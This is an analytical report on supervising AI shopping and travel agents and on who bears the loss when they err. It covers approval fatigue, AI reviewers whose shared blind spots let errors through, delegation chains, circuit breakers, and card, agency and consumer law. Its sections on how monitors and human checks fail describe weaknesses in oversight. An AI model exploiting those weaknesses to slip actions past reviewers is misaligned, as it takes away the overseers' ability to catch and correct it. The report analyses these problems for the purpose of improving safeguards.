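A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, so more of these went ahead than in either of the other groups. The comparison is less certain because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. But the result suggests that "ask me first" is a weak safeguard, because it only postpones the decision to a moment when saying yes is easy.

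### Why people stop reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to the requests. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests, but this is weak evidence of fatigue by itself because most of the requests are safe.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a better test. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, the testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check. A shopper sees far fewer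 requests than a programmer, and a £90 charge is easier to understand than a line of code, so approval fatigue is probably milder in household shopping, at least until agents handle dozens of small purchases a week.

Besides getting tired, people who oversee a system that is usually right tend to stop checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and found that training did little to prevent it. A better agent may therefore get less careful supervision. The paper also cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed four decades ago that as automation becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often and so are less practised when they do.

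Time pressure makes supervision worse. Software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping the review to keep a project moving. Some people turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In another 31, the request didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision.

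Asking people fewer and better questions may help more than telling them to concentrate. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests for individual actions. They may reject many plans over taste, so the gap doesn't show that they catch more errors, but they evidently read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists systems that already ask people to approve a plan instead of each step. A traveller could approve "Lisbon, 12 to 15 May, up to £600, refundable hotel" once, and software could then hold the agent to those terms.

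### The moral crumple zone

A person who approves an agent's actions without real control over them may still get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for cases where people wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains, a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone protects the system instead, because the blame falls on the nearest human.

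Elish drew the idea from well-known accidents. A newspaper column, *Moral crumple zones*, mentions the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane, and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

The shopping equivalent is a buyer who taps "approve" on a screen that doesn't show what matters. Her approval then becomes the best evidence that the purchase was her own fault. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system for keeping agents within legal limits. It openly accepts that an approval given without any evaluation still counts as the act of the person who gave it, just as a signature on a document does in law.

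That rule is reasonable for a shopper who ignored a clear price. It is much harder to defend when a company has designed the screen, set the pace and sent her forty similar requests that morning. A signed mandate can prove that she approved a purchase, but assigning blame fairly also requires evidence of what she could see and how often the system sent her requests.

### Cheap work and costly checks

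Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around the shortage of human attention. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The model compares two costs for each task:

**cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)**

**cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is clear ÷ expert's experience**

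More computing power makes automation cheaper, but verification gets cheaper much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long a mistake takes to show. A buyer can see within days whether the right detergent arrived, but she may not find out that her travel insurance is poor until she makes a claim. Experienced people can judge such things sooner, but they charge more, and the cost of checking rises if their wages grow faster than their experience.

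In the model, agents take over a task when automating it costs less than paying a person. Somebody checks the work only if checking costs less than the "verification budget", which is the most that a check is worth to whoever pays for it. These are the main quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Agent measurability | Share of tasks that agents can do for less than a person's wage |
| Human measurability | Share of tasks that people can afford to check |
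| Measurability gap | Agent measurability minus human measurability |
| Verifiable share | Share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to check |
| Alignment | How closely agents' work matches what people wanted, from 0 to 1 |

Catalini and colleagues then estimate how much unwanted work gets through:

**unchecked, unwanted output = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agents' work**

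Suppose a company's agents place 100 orders a month, staff can check 60, and one in ten of the unchecked orders is not what the company wanted. Staff miss four bad orders a month. If the agents' work grows tenfold to 1,000 orders and staff can still check only 60, they miss 94 bad orders, more than twenty times as many.

The researchers call this output a "Trojan Horse" externality. It looks like useful work, but when it isn't, the company that deploys the agents doesn't bear the whole loss. Each company can therefore gain from using agents it can't properly check, even though the economy as a whole loses.

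Two other effects make the problem worse over time. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a company that automates its junior jobs may later run short of people who can check the agents. Alignment also decays without maintenance. In the model, it settles at oversight ÷ (oversight + drift), where drift grows with the measurability gap. Keeping alignment at 90% takes nine times as much oversight as drift, on the model's scale. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends preserving people's skills through regular practice without AI and software that flags careless approvals.

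### AI that checks AI

Catalini and colleagues warn that using a second AI to check the first can create false confidence. If both AIs miss the same kinds of errors, the second approves the first one's mistakes. A larger share of the work then appears to have passed a check, but its quality does not improve.

Experiments support part of this warning. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges assessed the same 1,000 items. Their mistakes overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though if their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate weaker models because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given it themselves. The effect was strongest among models from the same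 company or family.

An automatic check that makes mistakes can still catch far more dangerous commands than a tired person. In Anthropic's study, people let most of the dangerous commands through, while the automatic check blocked 89%. It caught 800 that the human tester had approved. People caught only six of the commands it missed, or about 5%, so using both would have raised the total from 89% to just under 90%. That 5% is well below people's usual rate, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch.

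The two findings are compatible because an AI check is good at catching plainly dangerous actions but much less reliable at judging whether a plausible answer is true. A shopping agent needs both kinds of check. Software without AI can enforce a price limit or check a ticket's date against the one the user gave, and it doesn't share an AI model's blind spots. But two similar models may make the same mistake when judging whether a hotel is really quiet.

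*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often make people choose between constant permission requests and an AI reviewer they have little or no control over. If the same company supplies the agent and the reviewer, its commercial interests may affect both.

### How far to trust the model

The economic model explains well why checking matters more as agents get cheaper, but it can't yet predict how large the problem will be. Catalini and colleagues describe several parts, including the one on AI checking AI, as sketches that a later version will treat in full. Their measure of risk, the measurability gap, is also rough. If agents can do half of all tasks and people can check half, the gap is zero, even if the two halves don't overlap and people can check none of the tasks agents do.

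The model also takes little account of refunds. A shopper who can return shoes for free doesn't need to verify the agent's choice beforehand, and may never need an expert. For ordinary goods, a good returns policy can replace much of the human checking that is scarce in the model.

Catalini and colleagues recommend cryptographic records of what agents did, and suggest cryptocurrency systems as the easiest way to share them. Catalini co-founded the payments company Lightspark and helped create Diem, a digital currency backed by Facebook, so readers may want to discount that recommendation somewhat, though the case for better checking doesn't depend on it. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini doubts that limiting AI to assisting people would survive competitive pressure, and would rather governments encouraged tools that monitor AI's output and bring people back in when needed.

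### A booking that passes through three agents

Checking gets harder when an agent hands part of its task to another agent, which may hand it on again. This sequence is a delegation chain. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for such chains. Suppose a traveller asks her travel assistant for a flight to Lisbon on 12 May. The assistant hires another company's booking agent, which buys the ticket from the airline's agent. Under the proposal, proof of the work would travel back up the chain:

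1. The airline's agent issues the ticket and signs a confirmation.
2. The booking agent compares the name, date and fare with its order. It signs a report of the result and sends it up with the airline's confirmation.
3. The travel assistant checks the booking agent's work, and checks the attached signatures for evidence that the booking agent checked the airline's.
4. The traveller receives the ticket, and an investigator could later trace who asked whom to do what.

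The signed report is an attestation, a statement by one party about what another party is or did. The assistant relies on the report because it has no contract with the airline's agent, and the booking company may not want to reveal its suppliers. This depends on the booking agent checking properly, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify its methods.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to prove which company released a message and that the company above it in the delegation chain approved the hand-over. This helps investigators after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't stop a booking agent from buying a ticket for the wrong month and signing the report on it.

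Liability would follow the contracts. If the ticket is for 12 June, the traveller claims against the assistant's supplier, which claims against the booking company, which claims against the airline. No company in the chain could avoid liability by blaming a subcontractor. The traveller wouldn't have to find out which company was at fault, but this works only if each contract covers the loss and each company can pay.

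Tomašev and colleagues would also put money at risk before the work begins. The customer's payment goes into escrow, where a neutral party or program holds it until the task is complete. The agent that takes the job adds a bond, a deposit it loses if it fails. The work counts as successful unless the customer objects within a set period and posts a matching bond. A panel of people or AI agents then decides any dispute that software can't settle.

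In one of the paper's examples, an agent offers to do a $5 job and posts a bond of 50 cents. A bond that small would hardly make a booking agent careful with a $900 ticket. The traveller also might not notice that the agent booked the wrong date until she gets to the airport. If the dispute period has ended by then, the agent keeps the money and only its reputation suffers. The payment protocol AP2 has no escrow and no built-in way to take money back, so developers would have to add both.

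### Ten steps at 98%

Small error rates add up quickly along a chain. If a trip takes ten steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is:

**0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82**

Nearly one trip in five would contain a mistake. With twenty steps, the chance of success falls to 67%.

Errors in a real chain are unlikely to be independent. If several agents run on the same model, they may all misread the same date. Mistakes then cluster in fewer trips, so the share of trips without errors could be higher than 82%, up to 98%. But shared errors also weaken the checks, since an agent that has misread a date will approve a ticket for the wrong day.

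If a check at each step catches nine errors in ten and the agent fixes them, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the whole trip succeeds 98% of the time. To make such checks possible, Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until someone can verify each piece. An agent could split "book me a good trip" into a flight on a certain date, a hotel within a mile of the conference, and a transfer that arrives an hour before check-in closes. These pieces won't cover everything the traveller meant by "good", so she will still have to judge the rest herself.

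### Liability firebreaks

As a chain of delegation grows longer, it becomes unreasonable to expect the user to know who is in it. Tomašev and colleagues propose writing "liability firebreaks" into the contracts. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask her for new authority.

Suppose the travel assistant is about to use a booking agent it has never dealt with. Its supplier could guarantee the result. If 18% of trips go wrong and each costs an average of £100 to put right, the guarantee costs the supplier about £18 a trip. The better checks would cut that to about £2. Suppliers that check well could therefore offer much cheaper guarantees, which gives them a commercial reason to check.

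If the assistant stops to ask the traveller, "May I use this booking agent?", she probably knows less about the booking agent than the assistant does. She will tend to say yes, and may then bear the loss. A firebreak could therefore make her the moral crumple zone that Tomašev and colleagues want to avoid. A useful request would tell her what could go wrong, how much she could lose and what a safer choice would cost.

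Suppliers will prefer asking users to approve choices over paying when those choices go wrong, unless customers or the law push them to accept liability. For household users, a sensible default would be for the supplier to accept liability for any subcontractor it chooses, and to ask the user only about choices she can judge, such as whether to take a flight with a stop in Madrid.

### How closely to supervise

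The right amount of oversight depends largely on how easily someone can check a purchase and undo it. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents retry a failed task automatically if its effects are reversible, but would have them stop or call a person if the task is both important and irreversible. Applied to travel, the two conditions give roughly this:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
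| **Easy to undo** | Refundable hotel near a given address: the agent books, and software checks | Refundable hotel that "feels relaxing": the agent books, and the traveller reviews it before the cancellation deadline |
| **Hard to undo** | Non-refundable flight on a given date: software checks, then the traveller confirms | Non-refundable villa for a family reunion: the agent advises, and the traveller decides |

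The amount of money matters too, so a non-refundable £3 bus ticket doesn't deserve the same attention as a £900 flight.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes three sets of rules that a system could use to apply such a table. Some actions are always forbidden, some low-risk ones always go ahead, and a person decides the rest. Yan's experiment suggests that most people who write their own rules will leave nearly every action for a person to decide. Suppliers may need to offer defaults that settle more cases in advance, such as a ban on buying extras the user didn't request.

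Software also has to sort actions into the right group, and it makes mistakes. When Yan used an AI model to classify software tools by their consequences, a simulated "never" rule let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. This is another reason to back any such system with a hard spending limit.

### Limits for markets that move too fast

Even a well-designed request for approval can't prevent damage that happens before anyone can read it. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales faster than people could follow. Share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. American regulators reported that an automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised soon after trading resumed. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd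 prices.

Markets in which AI agents deal with one another may need circuit breakers, which are safeguards that stop activity automatically when something goes wrong. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents could make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people would have to set the limits beforehand. They imagine "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain ever faster to get their users better deals.

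Suppose an airline cancels a full flight at midnight and thousands of travel assistants try to rebook their users at once. They might drive up the price of the same few seats, cancel hotels in one city and book them in another, then reverse everything when a better flight appears. A price limit would protect each user from the worst offers. To stabilise the market as a whole, *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests waiting periods between bids and rising fees for agents that keep reassigning a task. It also proposes cancelling an agent's permissions throughout the delegation chain if its reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious.

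Circuit breakers have their own risks. One that stops every travel assistant could leave people stranded overnight. A competitor could also file false complaints to trip a breaker that depends on reputation. Tomašev and colleagues list this kind of sabotage among the threats to their system. Breakers based on total spending or the number of bookings per minute would be harder to manipulate.

For most shopping, a spending limit and an off switch will protect the buyer well enough. Circuit breakers matter for airlines, marketplaces and payment companies, which see traffic from many agents at once and can slow it down for everyone.

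### Proposals and tests

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a framework but reports no tests of it, and presents its changes to existing protocols as illustrations. Other researchers began to build similar systems in 2026, but the results so far come mainly from laboratories.

*AESP* (2026) turns parts of the framework into a payment protocol. Each action must pass eight fixed checks, doubtful cases wait for a person, and both sides sign their commitments. The paper includes a plan for testing the protocol's main claims. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds simple controls that would suit shopping, including a maximum length for the chain, an expiry date on each permission, and a rule requiring approval from several people, which a company could use for large orders.

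The most detailed test comes from *SentinelAgent* (2026), which aims to trace every action in a government agency's chain of agents to the person who authorised it. On a benchmark of 516 scenarios, the full system caught every attack and raised no false alarms. One component checks whether a task has kept its original purpose as it passes from agent to agent. It caught only 1.7% of malicious hand-overs at first, and 88.3% after training on 190 government examples. A travel company would probably need its own examples, and it would face attackers who could study the system and adapt.

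Common standards are at an early stage. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares several competing designs, including a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force for recording which person started a chain. All these designs depend on every agent in the chain taking part. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that the permission limits don't bind a sub-agent started outside the system. The remaining protection is that other participants will refuse to deal with it. But agents still place most of their orders through ordinary shop pages, which don't block such sub-agents.

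## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing?

When an AI agent makes a valid purchase that its user didn't want, the user will usually bear the loss. Card rules protect her from thieves and from sellers who don't deliver, but they don't cover an agent's bad judgement. She may have a claim against the agent's supplier, but the supplier's terms may limit it to a small sum.

### A $5,000 holiday

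In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer without checked bags from the airline's own agent. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman founded Integria AI, a company in this field, and may gain if the law requires the checks she recommends. Her example is still useful because anyone can test it against existing rules.

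Wagman doesn't price the mistakes. Suppose new flights cost $1,500, taxis to the beach $300 and the bags $200, so the family loses $2,000.

If the family notices quickly, they may lose much less. Airlines selling flights in the United States must let customers either hold a fare for 24 hours or cancel within 24 hours without penalty, if they book with the airline at least a week before departure. But somebody has to read the confirmation in time, which is the kind of work the family hired an agent to avoid.

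The case is easier to understand beside a theft and a plain software fault:

| | Stolen card | Duplicate order | The holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A thief books flights | A bug sends the family's order twice | The agent misjudges what the family wants |
| Did the family agree? | No | To one order | To every payment |
| Main evidence | The family never made the booking | Two identical orders for the same passengers | The family's request, and how the agent read it |
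| Who probably pays | The bank or the merchant | The airline or the agent's supplier | The family |

The duplicate order is clearly a mistake, because a family of four doesn't need eight seats. To judge the hotel booking, someone has to decide whether "near the beach" meant a short walk or a short drive.

### Why software is not a legal agent

The law of agency covers people who act for others, but not software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition, under which one person asks another to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees. Software doesn't meet this definition because it is not a person and cannot agree to anything.

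If a human travel agent had booked the wrong weekend, the family might still be bound by the booking, because the airline reasonably believed the agent could act for them. But the agent would owe them compensation for ignoring their instructions. When software makes the same booking, the family is still bound, and the software has no money to compensate them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), summarising an analysis by the firm Gamma Law, explains that American courts cannot order software to pay damages, so they have to find a person or company behind it who can be made to pay.

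The company that supplies the AI agent could be the family's legal agent, since the law treats a company as a person. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case in which a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells recruitment software. The theory was that Workday's screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it, so Workday itself could be liable. To make a similar argument, the family would have to show that the supplier had agreed to act for them. The supplier would probably reply that it had only provided a tool.

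### Contracts that no person reads

American law has long accepted that software can make a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds such contracts, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. The airline can therefore hold the family to their tickets.

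The state law lets a person escape the consequences of a mistake made while dealing with the other side's software, such as typing 11 instead of 1, if they got no chance to correct it. This rule fits the holiday example badly, because the family's own software made the error.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national laws. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. An optional article softens this rule. It prevents the other party from relying on the action if two conditions hold:

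1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

The wrong weekend probably meets the first condition but not the second, because neither the airline nor the hotel could know which weekend the family wanted. The bags are different because the airline's agent proposed leaving them out. If the family's agent had just asked for four checked bags, the airline may well have had reason to know that the family still expected them. The family might therefore recover $200 of the $2,000 under the optional article.

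Singapore's highest court considered a more extreme outcome in 2020. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had let a customer's trading program sell at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The judges asked what the programmer had known, found that he hadn't been aware of anyone's mistake, and ruled that the exchange had broken its contract by cancelling the trades. So even a price far from the market's may stand if the side that benefits had no reason to suspect a mistake.

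UNCITRAL's text has no legal force until a country enacts it, and consumer protection laws can override it. The text also leaves any claim against the agent's supplier to other law.

### What a bank has to refund

American rules treat credit and debit cards differently. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits a customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit. The family gave the agent their card to book a holiday, so the $50 limit is unlikely to protect them. They could dispute a charge for something that never arrived or wasn't as agreed, but the airline and the hotel provided what they had agreed to.

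Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from bank accounts. If a thief takes a debit card, the owner can limit her loss to $50 by reporting it within two business days. The rule defines an unauthorised transfer as one that "a person other than the consumer" starts without actual authority. Software isn't a person, so a bank could argue that the family made the transfer themselves with a tool. The definition also generally excludes transfers by someone the customer gave access to, until she tells the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised.

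In the European Union, a payment counts as authorised if the customer consented in the way she had agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but this rule doesn't require it to refund an authorised payment that she regrets. A fingerprint check before each purchase, as in the ChatGPT Wallet, makes theft much less likely, but it also makes it harder for the customer to deny that she consented.

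The case would be less clear if the agent had spent $6,000 despite the $5,000 limit. The family never agreed to the last $1,000, but the airline saw a valid card and no sign of the limit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), on a November banking conference, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A signed mandate with an enforced limit would have prevented the overspending.

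Fraud against the agent is another gap. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Parliament and regulators designed those rules for people who are tricked themselves. In RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, Arzu Abbasova asks who should bear the loss when the fraudster tricks only the agent, and argues that regulation has yet to catch up. A customer who never saw the fake shop has at least as strong a moral claim to a refund as one who was fooled by it.

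### Defective products and misleading chatbots

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this to software, expressly including AI systems, and helps claimants who would struggle to prove a technical defect. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. However, it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a family that has just lost money on flights can't use it.

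American courts likewise generally don't let people use product liability claims to recover purely financial losses, which they leave to contract law. According to CPI, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects plaintiffs to argue that agents have defective designs, lack safeguards or come without proper warnings. Florida's attorney general has already used this theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Such claims are more likely to succeed when an agent causes physical harm than when it books a bad hotel.

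Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) is the best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had been negligent, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

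Moffatt won because the seller's software gave him false information and he relied on it. In the holiday case, that reasoning could help the family only with the bags. They would have a good claim if the airline's agent had said that the cheaper fare still included bags, but a poor one if the new offer listed "cabin bag only" and their own agent missed it. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt had no agent buying for him.

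### What suppliers promise

That leaves the company that supplied the family's agent. OpenAI updated its terms on 30 September, the day after it announced its Dots agents. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, users must give clear instructions, set suitable limits and monitor the agents, and are liable for the agents' transactions.

OpenAI has also capped its liability. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability* puts the maximum at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with nothing for indirect losses. A subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of the family's $2,000, and OpenAI might call the taxi fares an indirect loss.

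Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protection for eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods, and leaves returns to merchants. Those protections fail in the holiday case for the reasons above.

In June, before OpenAI's update, ConductAtlas found that no agentic commerce platform had published terms that specifically settled who bears such losses. It also found that all the payment platforms sent disputes to private arbitration and barred class actions. If an agent overcharged a million people by $2 each, hardly anyone would go to arbitration, and the supplier could keep most of the $2 million.

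Consumer law may override some of these terms. In Britain, a business that provides a paid service to consumers must use reasonable care and skill, and cannot exclude that duty in its terms. Courts would have to decide whether providing an agent counts as such a service, and whether a careful agent would have booked the same weekend.

European travel law may fit the case even better. Under the Package Travel Directive, a business that agrees to arrange a package holiday booking is liable for errors made during the booking process, unless the traveller caused them. Legislators wrote this rule for travel companies, but if a court decided that an AI supplier had agreed to arrange the booking, the supplier would probably have to pay for the wrong weekend. The rule probably would not cover the disappointing hotel, because that was a poor choice rather than a booking error.

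### Where the loss could fall

Wagman lists five parties who might bear the loss: the user who gave an unclear instruction, the supplier whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent got better terms for itself, the platform that ranked the options, and the company that processed the payment. No rule currently determines which of them does, so Wagman expects every failure to become a dispute.

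*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, gives a worse example of the same problem. A user asks an agent for supplies to bake a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, and the company that deployed it could have required approval. The user could have not trusted it with purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can blame the others. The paper argues that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent it.

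Wagman suggests asking which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, a test that economists of law have used since the 1960s. Suppose that one trip in a hundred has the wrong dates and that each mistake costs $1,500. The expected loss is $15 a trip. These invented figures compare three precautions:

| Precaution | Cost per trip | Loss prevented per trip | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family rereads the dates | $1.00 | $10.50 | $9.50 |
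| The supplier's software compares the dates with the request | $0.05 | $13.50 | $13.45 |
| The airline gives agents' customers two days to cancel | $4.00 | $7.50 | $3.50 |

On these figures, the supplier should pay for wrong dates, because that gives it a reason to run the check, which reduces its expected bill from $15 to $1.50 a trip. If the family pays, the supplier saves five cents by skipping the check.

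The same test gives different answers for the other two mistakes. The airline's agent had removed the bags itself and could easily have disclosed this. For the hotel, the answer depends on what the family asked for. If they asked for somewhere within walking distance of the beach, the supplier could have checked a map. If they asked only for "somewhere nice", the family was best placed to prevent the mistake, by being more specific.

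Deciding every case this way would be absurdly expensive, since an investigation into $300 of taxi fares could cost more than the taxis. A fixed rule would be cheaper, though every candidate has drawbacks:

- **The user pays.** This is simple, keeps agents cheap and encourages clear instructions. But she cannot see how often the model makes mistakes, and the supplier has little reason to fix those that don't drive customers away.
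- **The supplier pays.** It can improve the agent and spread the cost over many customers. But people could blame the agent whenever they changed their minds, and a cautious supplier might make its agent ask permission for everything.
- **The merchant pays.** Merchants already handle returns and chargebacks. But the hotel did nothing wrong, and a rule like this would give shops a strong reason to block agents.
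- **The bank pays first.** The customer gets her money quickly from a company she already deals with, and the bank then recovers it from whoever was at fault. But banks may refuse agents' payments if recovery is difficult.

A mixed rule seems best for the holiday. The supplier would pay when its agent broke a limit that the family had recorded, such as the dates. The seller would pay for any change that its own agent failed to point out, and the family would bear losses over matters of taste that they never specified. The supplier would then owe $1,500 and the airline $200, while the family would lose up to $300, depending on what they had said about the beach. Recorded dates would also protect the supplier against a claim from a family that had changed their plans. The main weakness is that a supplier could avoid paying by recording few limits, so the rule would need a minimum list, perhaps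 including dates, total price and whether bookings are refundable.

### The chip-card precedent

Card companies have used liability for losses to change behaviour before. Chip cards are much harder to copy than cards with a magnetic stripe, but American shops were slow to buy terminals that could read them, partly because the bank that issued the card usually paid when someone used a counterfeit in a shop.

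In October 2015 the card networks changed this rule. If the customer's bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe, the shop or its bank now bore the loss when the card was counterfeited. In most other cases the customer's bank still paid. The change gave shops a direct reason to upgrade, and Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that upgraded fell by about three-quarters within roughly two years. Many thieves moved to online fraud, which the chip did not prevent.

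Wagman cites this liability shift as a model for agents. A similar rule might make a supplier pay when its agent buys without a signed mandate, and make a shop pay when it accepts an order that breaks a mandate it could have checked. This would work for the budget and the dates, because software can compare an order with a recorded limit, but not for the choice of hotel, because no device can establish that a family will like where it stays.

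Unlike the family, cardholders already had a legal right to a refund for counterfeit fraud when the 2015 shift moved losses between banks and merchants. A liability shift among companies would help the family only if the law or the card networks first gave them someone to claim from.

### Insurance, bonds and personhood

Clear rules would let suppliers buy insurance. It would cost at least $15 a trip on the figures above, or far less for a supplier whose software checks dates. Wagman argues more generally that companies can price and insure a risk once somebody is responsible for it. Suppliers currently have little reason to buy insurance because their terms leave most of the loss with customers.

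Some insurers sell related cover. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering companies whose AI tools perform badly, through a start-up called Armilla. Others, including WR Berkley, have moved to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Their caution makes sense because one faulty update could cause the same mistake in thousands of bookings on the same day. Car insurers rarely face this risk, since most crashes happen independently of one another.

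Governments could instead require a bond, which is money that a supplier sets aside before it may offer agents that spend. Suppose a supplier arranges 10,000 trips a month. If 1% go wrong in a normal month, it would owe $150,000, and a bond of that size would cover it. If an update made 20% go wrong, it would owe $3 million, and the same bond would cover only a twentieth of that. Meta or OpenAI could easily afford a $3 million bond, but requiring one might keep a small competitor or an open-source project out of the market.

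Shavit and colleagues mention that some scholars have proposed making the agent itself a legal person that must carry insurance. A company is already a legal person that can own property and pay damages, even without a body or feelings. A family with a claim could go straight to the agent's insurance without working out whether the model, the app or the search service was at fault. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the European Commission didn't adopt it.

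There are serious practical objections to making an agent a legal person that can be sued. Its money must come from somebody, and a supplier could put only $100 in its account and tell the family to sue the agent. Damages don't deter software that isn't affected by losing money. A supplier can also copy an agent, change its model or delete it, and it's unclear which version would owe the debt. Compulsory insurance could give the family the same fund without making the agent a legal person. Most countries already require car owners to have insurance.

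### Can private standards settle who pays?

Wagman argues that the companies writing technical standards for agents handle identity and payment messages well, because everyone benefits when systems work together. She thinks they handle liability badly, since "every party at the table would prefer the loss to land somewhere else".

The record so far largely supports her. Google's payment protocol leaves dispute procedures to others, OpenAI's terms make the user responsible for the transactions, and merchants remain responsible only for what they delivered. Customers have no part in setting these rules, which makes it easy to leave them with the loss.

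However, her own precedent counts against the argument, because private card networks designed the chip-card shift. They could do so because they profit when people trust cards, and because banks and shops had to follow their rules to handle card payments. A group of American merchants considered the result unfair and sued the networks over it. Visa and Mastercard could set similar conditions for agents that use their cards, but they have less power over agents that pay in other ways.

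The history of card protection also suggests that private rules work better when the law sets a minimum. Congress capped cardholders' losses from unauthorised credit card use at $50 in 1970 and gave them the right to dispute billing errors in 1974. The networks later promised customers that they would pay nothing for most fraud. This cost banks little more, because they already had to bear every loss above $50.

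Independent lawyers can also draft terms that no single industry controls. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft produced in May for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The institute hasn't adopted it, and it covers only contracts between businesses. Consumer contracts are harder because a family, unlike a company, can't negotiate over who pays and can only accept the terms or find another agent.

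### What governments and courts did in 2026

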